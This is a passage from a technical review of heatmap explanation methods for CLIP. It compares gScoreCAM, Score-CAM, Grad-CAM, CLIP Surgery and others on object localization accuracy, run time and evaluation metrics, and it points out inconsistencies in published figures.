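| gScoreCAM, top 100 | 54.97 | 19.25 |
| gScoreCAM, top 200 | 53.75 | 20.50 |
| gScoreCAM, top 300 | 56.61 | 20.83 |
| gScoreCAM, top 400 | 56.60 | 20.89 |
| gScoreCAM, top 500 | 57.38 | 20.89 |
| gScoreCAM, top 600 | 56.55 | 20.89 |
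| Score-CAM, all 3,072 | 57.78 | 20.43 |

Using 500 channels gave the best result, but Chen and colleagues chose 300 because it performs similarly and takes about 60% of the time. On ImageNet-v2, going from 100 to 200 channels lowers the result by 1.2 points, so differences of about a point are weak evidence that one setting is better.

Most of gScoreCAM's advantage over Grad-CAM comes from the score weighting. On ImageNet-v2, gScoreCAM is 17.7 points better than Grad-CAM, and applying score weights to randomly chosen channels achieves 16.2 of those points. On COCO, it achieves 7.0 of the 9.2 points. Choosing the channels by gradient adds the remaining 1.5 points on ImageNet-v2 and 2.3 on COCO.

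This split is approximate, because replacing Grad-CAM's weights with score weights also makes every weight positive. Part of the 16.2 points may come from that change rather than from the information in the scores. Chen and colleagues didn't test the top 300 channels with equal weights, which would have shown how well gradient selection works without scores.

Score-CAM uses all 3,072 channels. Using 300 random channels instead lowers accuracy by 2.7 points on ImageNet-v2 and 1.9 on COCO. Selecting the 300 by gradient, as gScoreCAM does, recovers about half of the loss on ImageNet-v2 and slightly more than all of it on COCO. The main benefit of gradient selection is therefore that gScoreCAM can skip 90% of the masked pictures with little effect on accuracy.

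There is less evidence that the other 90% of channels made the map worse. Chen and colleagues show examples in which the map gets noisier as $k$ rises from 300 to 3,072, but on ImageNet-v2, using all the channels worked better than any smaller number they tried. On COCO, where clutter should matter more, dropping channels helped by only 0.4 points. If the scores were scaled by 100, channels with low scores would already have had almost no weight in Score-CAM, which would explain these results.

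The best number of channels may also depend on the model and the task. Chen and colleagues kept $k=300$ for every version of CLIP, which is 10% of the channels in RN50x16, 12% in RN50x4 and 39% in ViT-B/32. Yang and colleagues, who use the same ranking in a different method, kept 500 channels for ImageNet-v2 and COCO, but 1,000 for locating parts of objects, such as a bird's wing, to avoid missing any.

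### Three ways to rank the channels

Chen and colleagues also compared three ways of reducing a channel's 144 gradients to one number, with $k=300$ in each case:

| Ranking criterion | ImageNet-v2 | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | 56.61 | 20.83 |
| Largest absolute gradient | 56.46 | 20.62 |
| Average absolute gradient | 54.57 | 20.35 |

Only the first criterion accounts for the gradient's sign. In the example with four channels, the fourth has an average gradient of −0.6, so its average absolute gradient is at least 0.6. If the lawn channel's gradients are all positive, its average absolute gradient is 0.5, so ranking by absolute gradient would select the fourth channel instead. The softmax would then give the fourth channel a positive weight, even though more activity in it would lower the score for "dog". Ranking by the signed average avoids this and restores some of the evidence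 against a prompt that Score-CAM's softmax removes.

In practice, the sign seems to matter little. The largest absolute gradient, which also ignores the sign, came within about 0.2 points of the signed average on both datasets. The average absolute gradient did 0.6 points worse than random selection on ImageNet-v2 but 1.8 points better on COCO.

### Why Grad-CAM's weights do poorly on CLIP

Grad-CAM's weights did little to favour the channels that best matched the object. In the overlap test, they scored 0.0390, barely better than the 0.0380 for equal weights. The choice of channels can make a large difference, since a random channel had an IoU of 0.145 with the object and the best channel had 0.76.

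The test is somewhat unfair to Grad-CAM, which uses negative weights to subtract the background. Chen and colleagues changed the method by setting those weights to zero and rescaling the others to add up to 1, yet they regard the result as an upper bound on the quality of Grad-CAM's weights.

The test also scores each channel separately, so a low weighted average doesn't always mean a poor combined map. Two channels that each cover half of a dog overlap poorly with it on their own, but their sum may cover it well.

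Chen and colleagues found that, across 4,000 random samples, about 47% of Grad-CAM's weights for CLIP were negative and the average map was negative everywhere. The channels have no negative values, so the negative cells must come from the weights. Grad-CAM's final ReLU sets these cells to zero, which leaves maps that cover little of the picture.

The cosine may be part of the reason. CLIP divides the image embedding by its length, so doubling every number in the embedding doesn't change the score. If $I_j$ is the $j$-th number in the embedding, it follows that

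$$\sum_j I_j\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial I_j}=0.$$

The positive and negative terms must cancel exactly, a constraint that an ordinary classifier's logit doesn't have. The equation applies directly only to the embedding, because attention pooling comes between the channels and the embedding. Still, it makes it less surprising that a large share of the weights are negative.

The sparse maps also explain an odd result in Chen and colleagues' measurement of noise. They used total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring points of a map and so is higher for speckled maps than for smooth ones. The average was 1,745 for equal weights, 1,363 for Score-CAM, 1,301 for gScoreCAM and 885 for Grad-CAM.

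Grad-CAM has the least noisy maps by this measure, although its boxes are much less accurate. A blank map would have a total variation of zero, so a low value can mean that a map is empty rather than clean. The difference in total variation between gScoreCAM and Score-CAM is also small, at about 5% or 62 units, while the standard deviation across each method's maps is roughly 400.

### Run time

Chen and colleagues timed each method on 200 image-prompt pairs with RN50x16 and one Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card.

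| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Group-CAM | 96 | 1 | 1.99 |
| gScoreCAM | 301 | 1 | 7.40 |
| Score-CAM | 3,073 | 0 | 55.75 |
| RISE | 8,001 | 0 | 166.57 |

gScoreCAM needs about a tenth of Score-CAM's forward passes but takes 13% of its time, so it is 7.5 times as fast. The difference is large in practice. One of Chen and colleagues' experiments on COCO covered about 14,600 objects. At these speeds, a single card would need 30 hours to explain them all with gScoreCAM and more than nine days with Score-CAM.

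Much of the running time comes from the size of the network. According to *Appendix for gScoreCAM*, RN50x16 takes 384×384-pixel images, while ViT-B/32 takes 224×224-pixel images. On ViT-B/32, the same 301 forward passes took 0.84 seconds.

gScoreCAM is still 35 times slower than Grad-CAM on RN50x16, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a major limitation. DecomCAM reduces the number of forward passes much further. It multiplies each channel by its average gradient and, by default, keeps the 100 channels with the highest averages. It then merges them with singular value decomposition, a technique that finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation across the channels. This leaves ten combined maps.

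DecomCAM scores each combined map against a blurred copy of the picture, much as Group-CAM does, but then applies a softmax to the ten scores to get the weights. The scale of the scores matters here too, because a softmax over raw cosine similarities would give the ten maps nearly equal weights.

Yang and colleagues timed DecomCAM on the smaller RN50, which has 2,048 channels, using a different graphics card. It took 0.18 seconds, compared with 45.3 for Score-CAM and 0.15 for Grad-CAM. DecomCAM seems to trade accuracy for speed. It got 13.9% of COCO boxes right on RN50x16, while Chen and colleagues report 20.8% for gScoreCAM, although neither group tested the two methods side by side.

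gScoreCAM's advantage over Score-CAM also depends on how many prompts someone wants to explain for the same picture. Chen and colleagues timed every image-prompt pair separately. But Score-CAM can reuse the embeddings of its 3,072 masked pictures for every prompt, whereas gScoreCAM chooses a new set of 300 channels each time. If it stores nothing, it processes more masked pictures than Score-CAM from the eleventh prompt on, and COCO's 80 class names would require 24,000. If it also stores its embeddings, it never needs more than 3,072 masked pictures, but it still needs a backward pass for each prompt, and its lead shrinks as the selections for different prompts cover more of the channels.

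## How accurately do the maps locate a named object?

Researchers usually measure localization accuracy by comparing a heatmap with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object. The prompt names something known to be in the picture. Chen and colleagues call their version of this test zero-shot object detection, but it is easier than ordinary detection, in which the system must also work out which objects are present.

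### From a heatmap to a box

A heatmap has no sharp edges, so comparing it with an annotated box requires a rule for drawing a box from it. *Appendix for gScoreCAM* gives the procedure for most of the tests:

1. Stretch the heatmap to the size of the picture, blending smoothly between neighbouring cells.
2. Pick a threshold, and mark every pixel whose value lies above it.
3. Trace the outline of each connected marked region.
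4. Draw the smallest upright rectangle around each outline.
5. Keep the largest rectangle.

Otsu's method picks the threshold in step 2. It tries every possible threshold and keeps the one that maximizes

$$w_0\,w_1\,(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2,$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of pixels below and above the threshold, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their average values. The result splits the map into a dark part and a bright part that differ as much as possible. The method needs only the map itself, so each picture gets its own threshold without any annotations.

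The next step is to compare the predicted box with the annotated one by IoU. Suppose the annotated box around a dog is 200 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 50 pixels too far right and 20 too low. The boxes overlap by 150 × 80 = 12,000 pixels. Together they cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 12,000 = 28,000 pixels, so the IoU is 12,000/28,000, or 0.43. This is below the usual requirement of 0.5, even though most people would say that the box has found the dog.

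Box accuracy, or BoxAcc, is the share of boxes that pass. For $N$ objects, a map threshold $\tau$ and a required IoU of $\delta$, it is

$$\text{BoxAcc}(\tau,\delta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{IoU}(\text{box}_n(\tau),B_n)\ge\delta\right],$$

where $B_n$ is the annotated box and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues use this measure for COCO and PartImageNet, with $\delta=0.5$ and Otsu's thresholds.

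For ImageNet-v2 they use MaxBoxAccV2, which takes the best result over all thresholds and averages it over three IoU requirements:

$$\text{MaxBoxAccV2}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{\delta\in\{0.3,\,0.5,\,0.7\}}\max_\tau\,\text{BoxAcc}(\tau,\delta).$$

The box around the dog would pass at 0.3 and fail at 0.5 and 0.7. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) defines the measure as also drawing a box around every marked region and counting the one that fits best instead of the largest. Chen and colleagues' formula leaves out this change, so it isn't clear which version they ran. Either way, percentages on ImageNet-v2 and COCO aren't directly comparable.

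### The threshold problem

MaxBoxAccV2 takes the maximum over thresholds because earlier papers chose their thresholds in different ways, as Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*. They studied weakly supervised localization, in which a network has to locate objects after learning only from labels for whole pictures. Many papers used a fixed threshold, often 20% of the map's maximum, while others tuned it, sometimes on the test pictures.

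A fixed threshold favours some methods for reasons unrelated to how well their maps separate the object from the background. If one map is bright only on a duck's face and another is bright over its whole body, a threshold of 20% may produce a much better box from the second. But a lower threshold might produce an equally good box from the first, because both maps may give the duck's pixels higher values than the background.

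Choe and colleagues therefore gave every method its best threshold and the same number of annotated pictures for tuning, and most of the apparent progress since 2016 disappeared. The original CAM averaged 63.5% on ImageNet across three networks, and the five later methods ranged from 1.4 points worse to 0.3 points better. A simple model trained directly on the tuning pictures, ten for each class, reached 66.3%.

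Finding the best threshold requires annotations of the test pictures, so these figures are slightly optimistic. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) reports that, with the original CAM on ImageNet, choosing the threshold on separate annotated pictures lowered accuracy only from 64.06% to 63.90%. When automatically generated boxes replaced the human annotations, those generated with CLIP worked almost as well, but those from one of the other two generators lowered accuracy to 46.97%.

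Some errors remain at any threshold. Suppose a map gives each patch of a picture the exact probability that the picture shows a duck, judging by that patch alone. Photographs of ducks contain a lot of water and few visible feet, so a patch of water may be better evidence of a duck than a patch of foot. Any threshold low enough to include the feet would then include the water. Choe and colleagues prove that such a map can outline the object perfectly only if every part of the object is at least as strong a sign of the class as every part of the background. They suggest training on more pictures of water without ducks.

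### Measures that need no threshold

The pointing game checks only whether the brightest point of the map lies inside the annotated box or outline. It needs no threshold, but it doesn't measure the map's extent. A map that marks only a dog's nose passes, even though a box drawn from it would be far too small.

Wang and colleagues introduced an energy-based version that uses the whole map. It adds up the map's values inside the annotated box $B$ and divides by the total:

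$$\text{Energy}=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in B}L_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}}.$$

The Score-CAM paper tested its method on an image classifier, before CLIP existed, using 500 random ImageNet pictures, each with a single annotated box covering at most half the picture. On average, 63.7% of Score-CAM's map lay inside the box, compared with 49.3% for Grad-CAM++, 48.1% for Grad-CAM and 36.3% for RISE.

On this measure, a map with the same value everywhere would get a score equal to the box's share of the picture, which could be as high as 50% here. Wang and colleagues don't give the average share, so it is hard to tell how far Grad-CAM's 48.1% is above a uniform map's score. Score-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM is still large, but it was measured with a classifier, on pictures with one annotated object.

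When annotators have outlined the object, pixel average precision measures how well the map ranks the object's pixels above all others. At each threshold, pixels with values above it are marked. Precision is the share of marked pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that are marked. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a map with the same value everywhere scores the percentage of the image that the object covers.

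### gScoreCAM's results

Chen and colleagues tested gScoreCAM on three datasets of increasing difficulty: ImageNet-v2, COCO and PartImageNet. For ImageNet-v2, they used the 18,532 boxes drawn by Choe and colleagues. For PartImageNet, which has boxes around parts of objects, such as a bird's head or wing, they used the 4,598 test pictures. The prompt was either the class name alone or the class name followed by the part.

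They ran the main tests on RN50x16 and repeated most of them on RN50x4, a smaller ResNet CLIP with 2,560 channels of 9 × 9 cells. The table includes LayerCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each cell separately. All figures are percentages.

| Method | ImageNet-v2, RN50x16 | COCO, RN50x16 | PartImageNet, RN50x16 | ImageNet-v2, RN50x4 | COCO, RN50x4 | PartImageNet, RN50x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
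| XGrad-CAM | 24.24 | 5.60 | 2.93 or 6.57 | 18.94 | 6.11 | 5.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 38.90 | 11.59 | 10.91 | 32.61 | 9.86 | 9.60 |
| RISE | 41.39 | 7.26 | 8.69 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| LayerCAM | 43.70 | 9.19 | 12.42 | 47.01 | 9.87 | 13.36 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 44.15 | 9.68 | 6.57 or 2.93 | 46.23 | 10.68 | 8.00 |
| Group-CAM | 50.85 | 13.06 | 6.16 | 22.77 | 1.29 | 3.01 |
| Score-CAM | 57.78 | 20.43 | 15.76 | 57.99 | 21.31 | 15.39 |
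| gScoreCAM | 56.61 | 20.83 | 16.34 | 58.76 | 22.17 | 16.22 |

Score-CAM and gScoreCAM are the most accurate methods in this comparison. On ImageNet-v2, gScoreCAM's result is only 1.1 times that of Group-CAM and 1.5 times that of Grad-CAM, so Chen and colleagues overstate the gap on this dataset when they write that gScoreCAM is "around 2 to 4×" more accurate than the methods other than Score-CAM.

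The order of the top two methods is less certain. gScoreCAM leads in five of the six columns, but always by less than a percentage point. Its lead on COCO with RN50x16 is 0.4 points, which is not much larger than the standard error of roughly 0.3 points for a result near 21% on about 14,600 objects.

The ranking on COCO also depends on the threshold. In *Appendix for gScoreCAM*, Chen and colleagues replaced Otsu's method with a fixed threshold for each CAM method, tuned on 100 training pictures per class. Score-CAM then got 20.74% and gScoreCAM 20.27%, which put Score-CAM ahead. Chen and colleagues call the threshold's effect trivial. That is fair for the comparison with Grad-CAM, which changed by only 0.4 points, but not for the comparison between gScoreCAM and Score-CAM. The tests support the claim that gScoreCAM matches Score-CAM in about an eighth of the running time, but they don't show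 that it locates objects better overall.

### Errors in the published figures

Several numbers in the paper conflict. Chen and colleagues say they used all 50,000 pictures in COCO's 2017 validation set, but that set has 5,000. The larger number is probably a slip, because their test of object size covers about 14,600 objects. That would be about three objects per picture with 5,000 pictures, but only about 0.3 with 50,000.

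The PartImageNet figures for XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are swapped between two results tables, so the table above lists both values. The two tables also differ on Score-CAM's PartImageNet result (15.76 and 15.67), but neither conflict changes gScoreCAM's rank.

The differences between the paper and its appendix matter more. With ViT-B/32 and Otsu's method, gScoreCAM's accuracy on COCO is 12.73% in the paper but 10.10% in the appendix. GAME, an attention-based method for transformers, gets 12.82% in both. The two methods are therefore about equal in the paper, as Chen and colleagues claim, but gScoreCAM is 2.7 points behind in the appendix. Group-CAM's result on COCO differs even more, at 13.06% in the paper and 4.52% in the appendix. It is also the only method whose accuracy falls sharply on RN50x4, so its figures are probably the least reliable in the comparison.

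### How well does a blob in the centre do?

Choe and colleagues included a baseline that doesn't use the picture. It is a round blob that fades from the centre towards the edges. Thresholding it gives the same centred box for every picture, with the size set by the best threshold. This baseline reached 52.5% on ImageNet's validation pictures.

Chen and colleagues quote this number to show that ImageNet-v2 is relatively easy. gScoreCAM's 56.61% is only four points higher than the score of the blob, which uses neither the picture nor the prompt. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM, Group-CAM and RISE all score lower than the blob.

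However, the 52.5% comes from the older measure, which only requires an IoU of 0.5. Choe and colleagues' appendix repeats that number for MaxBoxAccV2, but *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, the extended version, gives 48.9%. Against this fairer baseline, gScoreCAM leads by 7.7 points and Group-CAM by 2. Both baseline figures are for ImageNet's own validation images, so the blob may score somewhat differently on ImageNet-v2.

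The blob does well because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and fill much of the frame with it. A heatmap method could therefore get most of its ImageNet-v2 result by highlighting whatever is large and central. The dataset also can't show whether a map responds to the prompt, because most pictures contain only one obvious object. COCO tests this better. If a picture shows a person, a racket and a ball, the map has to change with the prompt to get all three boxes right.

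### What 21% on COCO means

On COCO, gScoreCAM draws an acceptable box for about one object in five, even though the prompt names an object that is in the picture. Most of the boxes would need correcting before they could be used as labels.

Some of the four out of five maps that fail may still point to the right object. A map that marks only the head of a giraffe produces a box that is too small, and a correct map of six chairs around a table may produce one large box that matches none of them. The coarse grid also makes precise boxes difficult. According to *Appendix for gScoreCAM*, the average COCO object covers 4.9% of the picture. A square object of that size is about 22% as wide as the picture, or 2.7 cells of RN50x16's 12 × 12 grid. If a box of the right size is off by one cell in one direction, its IoU is 1.7/3.7, or about 0.45, and it counts as wrong.

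A finer grid alone doesn't ensure higher accuracy, though. gScoreCAM was slightly more accurate on RN50x4, at 22.17%, even though that model's grid has only 9 × 9 cells.

Chen and colleagues also compare gScoreCAM's 20.83% with GAME's 12.82% on the same dataset. gScoreCAM and its network gave better boxes, but GAME ran on a different network, ViT-B/32, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the heatmap method.

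### Crowded scenes, small objects and large regions

To see where gScoreCAM helps, Chen and colleagues split the COCO results by the number of classes in the picture. They combined COCO's labels with those of LVIS, which covers many more kinds of objects in the same pictures, and kept only pictures with one object per class. This gave 1,150 samples with one to three classes, 2,790 with four to six and 874 with seven to nine.

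The IoU of every method fell as the number of classes rose, but gScoreCAM's fell least. With four or more classes, its median IoU was about 0.03 higher than Score-CAM's and 0.07 to 0.10 higher than those of Grad-CAM and GAME. Chen and colleagues attribute gScoreCAM's advantage on COCO to this smaller drop, since about 61% of the validation pictures have more than three objects. But objects in crowded pictures also tend to be smaller, and the test doesn't separate the effect of object size from that of the number of classes.

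A second test split the samples by how much of the picture the object covered. On both COCO and PartImageNet, gScoreCAM had a higher IoU than Score-CAM when the object covered less than a third of the picture, and a lower IoU when it covered more than two thirds. This fits Score-CAM's tendency to mark larger areas, which helps with large objects and hurts with small ones.

The number of samples in each group is very uneven. On COCO, the group with the smallest objects had 13,811 samples, the middle group had 607, and the group with the largest objects had 210. The first group includes objects that fill 30% of a picture, so the test provides little evidence about tiny objects.

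*Appendix for gScoreCAM* adds a test on regions without a compact shape. It uses ten categories from ADE20K, a dataset of outlined scenes, including sky, sea, grass and road. gScoreCAM had the highest average IoU:

| Method | RN50x16 | RN50x4 |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 0.061 | 0.068 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.141 | 0.073 |
| Group-CAM | 0.168 | 0.161 |
| Score-CAM | 0.190 | 0.198 |
| gScoreCAM | 0.216 | 0.211 |

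Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that gScoreCAM also works best on large targets. That seems to conflict with Score-CAM's advantage on large objects, but these regions cover only 17.5% of the picture on average, so most would probably fall in the smallest group of the size test.

The scores are also low in absolute terms. A map that marks the entire picture carries no information about where the object is, and its IoU equals the fraction of the picture that the region covers, so it would average about 0.175. gScoreCAM scores only 0.04 higher, and Grad-CAM and Group-CAM score lower.

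### Results from 2025 and 2026

In more recent comparisons, gScoreCAM has done worse than methods designed specifically for CLIP or for vision transformers. *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) tested seven methods on paintings from two datasets, IconArt and ArtDL, using prompts that named figures and symbols such as "angel", "Saint Sebastian" and "lily". The seven included two newer methods, CLIP Surgery and LeGrad. CLIP Surgery changes CLIP's attention so that the text can be compared with each part of the picture, and LeGrad combines the gradients of a transformer's attention across layers.

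Schneider used the best threshold for each method and drew a box around the largest region. The figures are percentages of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5, and small objects cover less than 1% of the painting.

| Method | IconArt | ArtDL | ArtDL, small objects | ArtDL, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Surgery | 14.8 | 30.2 | 7.2 | 53.0 |
| LeGrad | 13.7 | 25.5 | 4.6 | 46.8 |
| gScoreCAM | 11.2 | 17.3 | 2.1 | 35.0 |
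| Score-CAM | 10.4 | 16.7 | 1.3 | 34.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 3.6 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 7.9 |

LeGrad ran on ViT-B/32 and the other methods on RN50x16. The results confirm two of Chen and colleagues' findings on very different pictures. gScoreCAM and Score-CAM perform similarly and far better than Grad-CAM, and gScoreCAM does better than Score-CAM on small objects. However, gScoreCAM also does slightly better than Score-CAM on ArtDL's large objects, and Grad-CAM does better than both on ArtDL's small objects. Grad-CAM's sparse maps may be an advantage when the correct box is tiny.

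Schneider derived the channel weights of gScoreCAM and Score-CAM from cosine similarities. If the code applied a softmax to these similarities without scaling them up first, the weights would have been nearly equal, which would have put both methods at a disadvantage.

Schneider also asked 33 people, mostly with basic knowledge of art history, to mark the relevant part of a painting and then rank the seven maps by how well they matched. CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and Score-CAM got the best average ranks. gScoreCAM was close behind, though its ranks varied more, and Grad-CAM and its variants came last. People agreed strongly on a concrete target such as a snake but hardly at all on "lustful", where it isn't clear what a correct map would look like.

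In October 2026, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PCLM*, compared methods on objects that together cover less than 5% of the picture. They used ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with a 14 × 14 grid, and measured pixel average precision. They also ran some methods on nine overlapping windows of the picture, each enlarged to full size, and averaged the resulting maps. These are the results on 2,978 COCO queries:

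| Method | Whole picture | Nine enlarged windows |
|---|---|---|
| gScoreCAM | 4.86 | Not tested |
| CCI | 5.61 | Not tested |
| Grad-CAM | 18.90 | Not tested |
| Grad-ECLIP | 22.46 | 29.12 |
| CLIP Surgery | 26.01 | 36.08 |
| LeGrad | 27.77 | 19.58 |
| PCLM | 27.70 | 41.71 |

gScoreCAM's 4.86% is close to useless, because a flat map would get the objects' average share of the picture, which is somewhere below 5%. But this isn't a fair test of the method as Chen and colleagues designed it. They developed it for ResNets and use the second-to-last layer on transformers, whereas Ye and colleagues used the last layer and selected channels by the gradient of the class token. The result shows that the method transfers badly to this setting, not that it fails on ResNet CLIP.

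The other rows better reflect the current state of the field. Enlarging windows of the picture raised CLIP Surgery's result by ten points without changing CLIP's weights, so small objects are hard to locate partly because few patches cover them. LeGrad got worse with the same windows, so the benefit depends on whether scores from separate windows can be combined.

PCLM, Ye and colleagues' own method, is the most accurate, but it uses no text prompt, so its map can't explain a CLIP score for a prompt. It takes five example pictures in which someone has outlined the object, averages CLIP's features for the object and for the background, and marks the patches that resemble the object average more than the background average.

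The ranking also changes with the pictures. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) reports that its method, which combines gradients with weights for each patch, beat CLIP Surgery at the pointing game on 12,419 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects. In Ye and colleagues' test on whole pictures, Grad-ECLIP scored 73.05% on photographs of pets, against 63.20% for CLIP Surgery, but it scored lower than CLIP Surgery on all three datasets of everyday scenes.

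Methods that explain CLIP's predictions faithfully do not always outline objects accurately. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) introduced CCI, which was the best of the methods compared in the paper at finding pixels whose removal lowers CLIP's accuracy, but was almost as bad as gScoreCAM at locating small objects.

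## Why do CLIP's maps often mark the background, and why does gScoreCAM do worse on vision transformers?

gScoreCAM locates objects much less accurately on ViT CLIP than on ResNet CLIP. It relies on channels that keep track of position, and a transformer's patch tokens do this less reliably. In CLIP the patch tokens also have an odd property, which is that the patches most similar to a prompt often lie outside the object it names.

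### gScoreCAM on patch tokens

On ViT-B/32, Chen and colleagues drop the class token, which has no position in the picture. They use the 7 × 7 grid of patch tokens from the second-to-last layer because patch tokens in the last layer have no gradient. They then run gScoreCAM as usual, with 300 of the 768 channels.

The table compares the results with those on RN50x16 and with GAME, which combines attention with gradients. All figures are percentages of correct boxes.

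| Method and model | ImageNet-v2 | COCO | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| gScoreCAM, RN50x16 | 56.61 | 20.83 | 16.34 |
| gScoreCAM, ViT-B/32 | 45.26 | 12.73 | 10.67 |
| GAME, ViT-B/32 | 47.79 | 12.82 | 11.80 |

On ViT-B/32, gScoreCAM matches GAME on COCO and scores slightly lower on the other two datasets. Both score below the centred blob that Choe and colleagues used as a baseline on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues list the poor results on transformers among their method's limitations.

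The coarser grid of ViT-B/32 may explain part of gScoreCAM's drop in performance, but the results on RN50x4 show that a coarser grid doesn't always hurt.

A more basic difference is that ResNet CLIP's channels come out of a ReLU and can't be negative, while a transformer's token channels can. A strongly negative value can therefore mark a dog. Suppose a channel is −5 on the dog and 0 elsewhere, and the score rises as the value falls. The channel's gradient is then negative, so Grad-CAM multiplies two negative numbers and correctly marks the dog. gScoreCAM keeps the channels with the highest gradients, so it would probably drop this one. If it kept the channel, the mask would be 0 on the dog and 1 everywhere else, which hides the dog. Nobody has measured how much this lowers accuracy.

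### Brighter outside the object than inside

The simplest CLIP heatmap shows the cosine similarity between the prompt and each patch token from the last layer, after projecting the token into the embedding space as if it were the class token. It needs no gradients or masks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied these similarity maps in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* and proposed CLIP Surgery to correct them. For ResNet CLIP, they used the cells of the attention pooling layer instead of patches.

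To measure whether a map favours the object, they rescaled it to the range from 0 to 1 and compared its average inside the object's outline, $\bar M_{\text{in}}$, with its average outside, $\bar M_{\text{out}}$. The mean score contrast (mSC) is the difference, averaged over the pictures of each class and then over the classes:

$$\text{mSC}=\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{classes}}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{pictures}}\left(\bar M_{\text{in}}-\bar M_{\text{out}}\right).$$

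If a map averages 0.3 on a dog and 0.5 on the lawn around it, its contrast is −20%. IoU is never negative, so it can't show that a map marks the background more strongly than the object.

Li and colleagues tested two ResNets and three vision transformers on four datasets, and the mSC was negative in all 20 cases, from −9.9% to −27.9%. The maps contain information about the object's position, but with the wrong sign. Swapping bright and dark, a method called RCLIP, raised the average IoU on ImageNet pictures from 28.2% to 54.5% with ResNet-50 and from 27.9% to 48.0% with ViT-B/16. The same group presented RCLIP in an earlier paper, *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022), which also found pictures where the similarity map was already the right way round.

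Work from 2026 confirms the reversal on transformers. In *CLIP Tricks You*, Lee and Choi (2026) ranked the 576 patch tokens of a ViT-L/14 by their similarity to a phrase such as "player", and the patches on the object itself mostly ranked near the bottom. *CLIP Tricks You* and *AnchorPrune* (2026) use this reversal in models that feed CLIP's tokens to a language model. Such a model can save computation by discarding most of the tokens, and its results improve if it keeps those least similar to the text.

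The patch tokens of a transformer's last layer play no part in the CLIP score. Li and colleagues' maps compare these tokens with the text, so they don't establish the paper's conclusion that CLIP tends to focus on the background. A reversed map shows that a patch token on the lawn resembles the word "dog" more than a patch token on the dog does, but not that the lawn raised the score.

### Attention between unrelated regions

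Li and colleagues blame the reversal on attention. In each attention layer, every token produces a query, a key and a value, using three different sets of learned weights. The layer compares each token's query with all the keys, turns the results into percentages with a softmax, and mixes the values in those proportions. With the queries, keys and values stacked in matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and a scale $s$, the output is

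$$A_{\text{raw}}=\text{softmax}(s\,QK^{\top})\,V.$$

Nothing in CLIP's training requires a dog patch to attend to other dog patches. Suppose the values of dog patches have a similarity of 0.30 with "dog" and those of grass patches have 0.10. If a dog patch's mixture is 80% grass and 20% dog, its similarity falls to 0.14. If a grass patch's mixture is 70% dog and 30% grass, its similarity rises to 0.24, so the map marks the grass more strongly than the dog.

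CLIP Surgery replaces the queries and keys with the values themselves:

$$A_{\text{con}}=\text{softmax}(s\,VV^{\top})\,V.$$

Each patch now attends mainly to itself and to patches with similar content, provided the value vectors have similar lengths. If dog and grass patches each take 90% from their own kind, the dog patch in the example ends up at 0.28 and the grass patch at 0.12.

As evidence, Li and colleagues took the patch most similar to the prompt and measured how much of its attention fell on the object. The new attention concentrated on the object in most pictures, but the original attention did so in only a few. A weakness of this test is that a patch chosen from a reversed map will often lie in the background, where attending to other background patches would not be a mistake.

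A second change concerns the feed-forward networks, which process each token separately after every attention layer. Li and colleagues compared the output of each module with the text embeddings of the correct classes. The last feed-forward network's output had a cosine of only 0.12 with them, lower than the final score of class names that don't apply to the picture. CLIP Surgery therefore adds a second path that leaves these networks out. If $x_i$ is the input to layer $i$ in the unmodified model and $f$ is the new attention, the second path starts at layer $d$ and accumulates attention outputs only:

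$$\hat x_{d+1}=f(x_d)+x_d,\qquad \hat x_{i+1}=f(x_i)+\hat x_i\quad\text{for } i>d.$$

The original path runs alongside unchanged and supplies every $x_i$. Li and colleagues set $d$ to 7 and found that other values made little difference. They then tested the parts separately on PASCAL Context, a set of outlined scenes, with ViT-B/16:

| Version | mSC (%) |
|---|---|
| Original CLIP | −16.73 |
| New attention in the last layer only | 29.13 |
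| New attention in several layers, no second path | −7.73 |
| New attention in several layers, with the second path | 32.30 |
| Second path with feed-forward outputs only | −4.28 |
| Second path with attention outputs only | 34.32 |

Changing the last layer alone gives about 90% of the total improvement. Changing several layers without the second path brings the reversal back, because each altered layer then receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

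### Does attention cause the reversal?

The repair clearly works, but a medicine that works doesn't prove the diagnosis. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, took the last layer of the unmodified model apart. At each stage they compared the patches with the name of an object in a COCO picture. They recorded the average similarity inside the object's box minus the average outside, and how often the most similar patch lay inside the box. These are the results for ViT-B/16:

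| Stage of the last layer | Inside minus outside | Best patch inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Input | −0.013 | 15.7% |
| Attention output | 0.091 | 48.9% |
| Attention output added to the input | −0.043 | 19.2% |
| Final output | −0.042 | 19.9% |
| Each patch's contribution to the class token | 0.275 | 65.7% |

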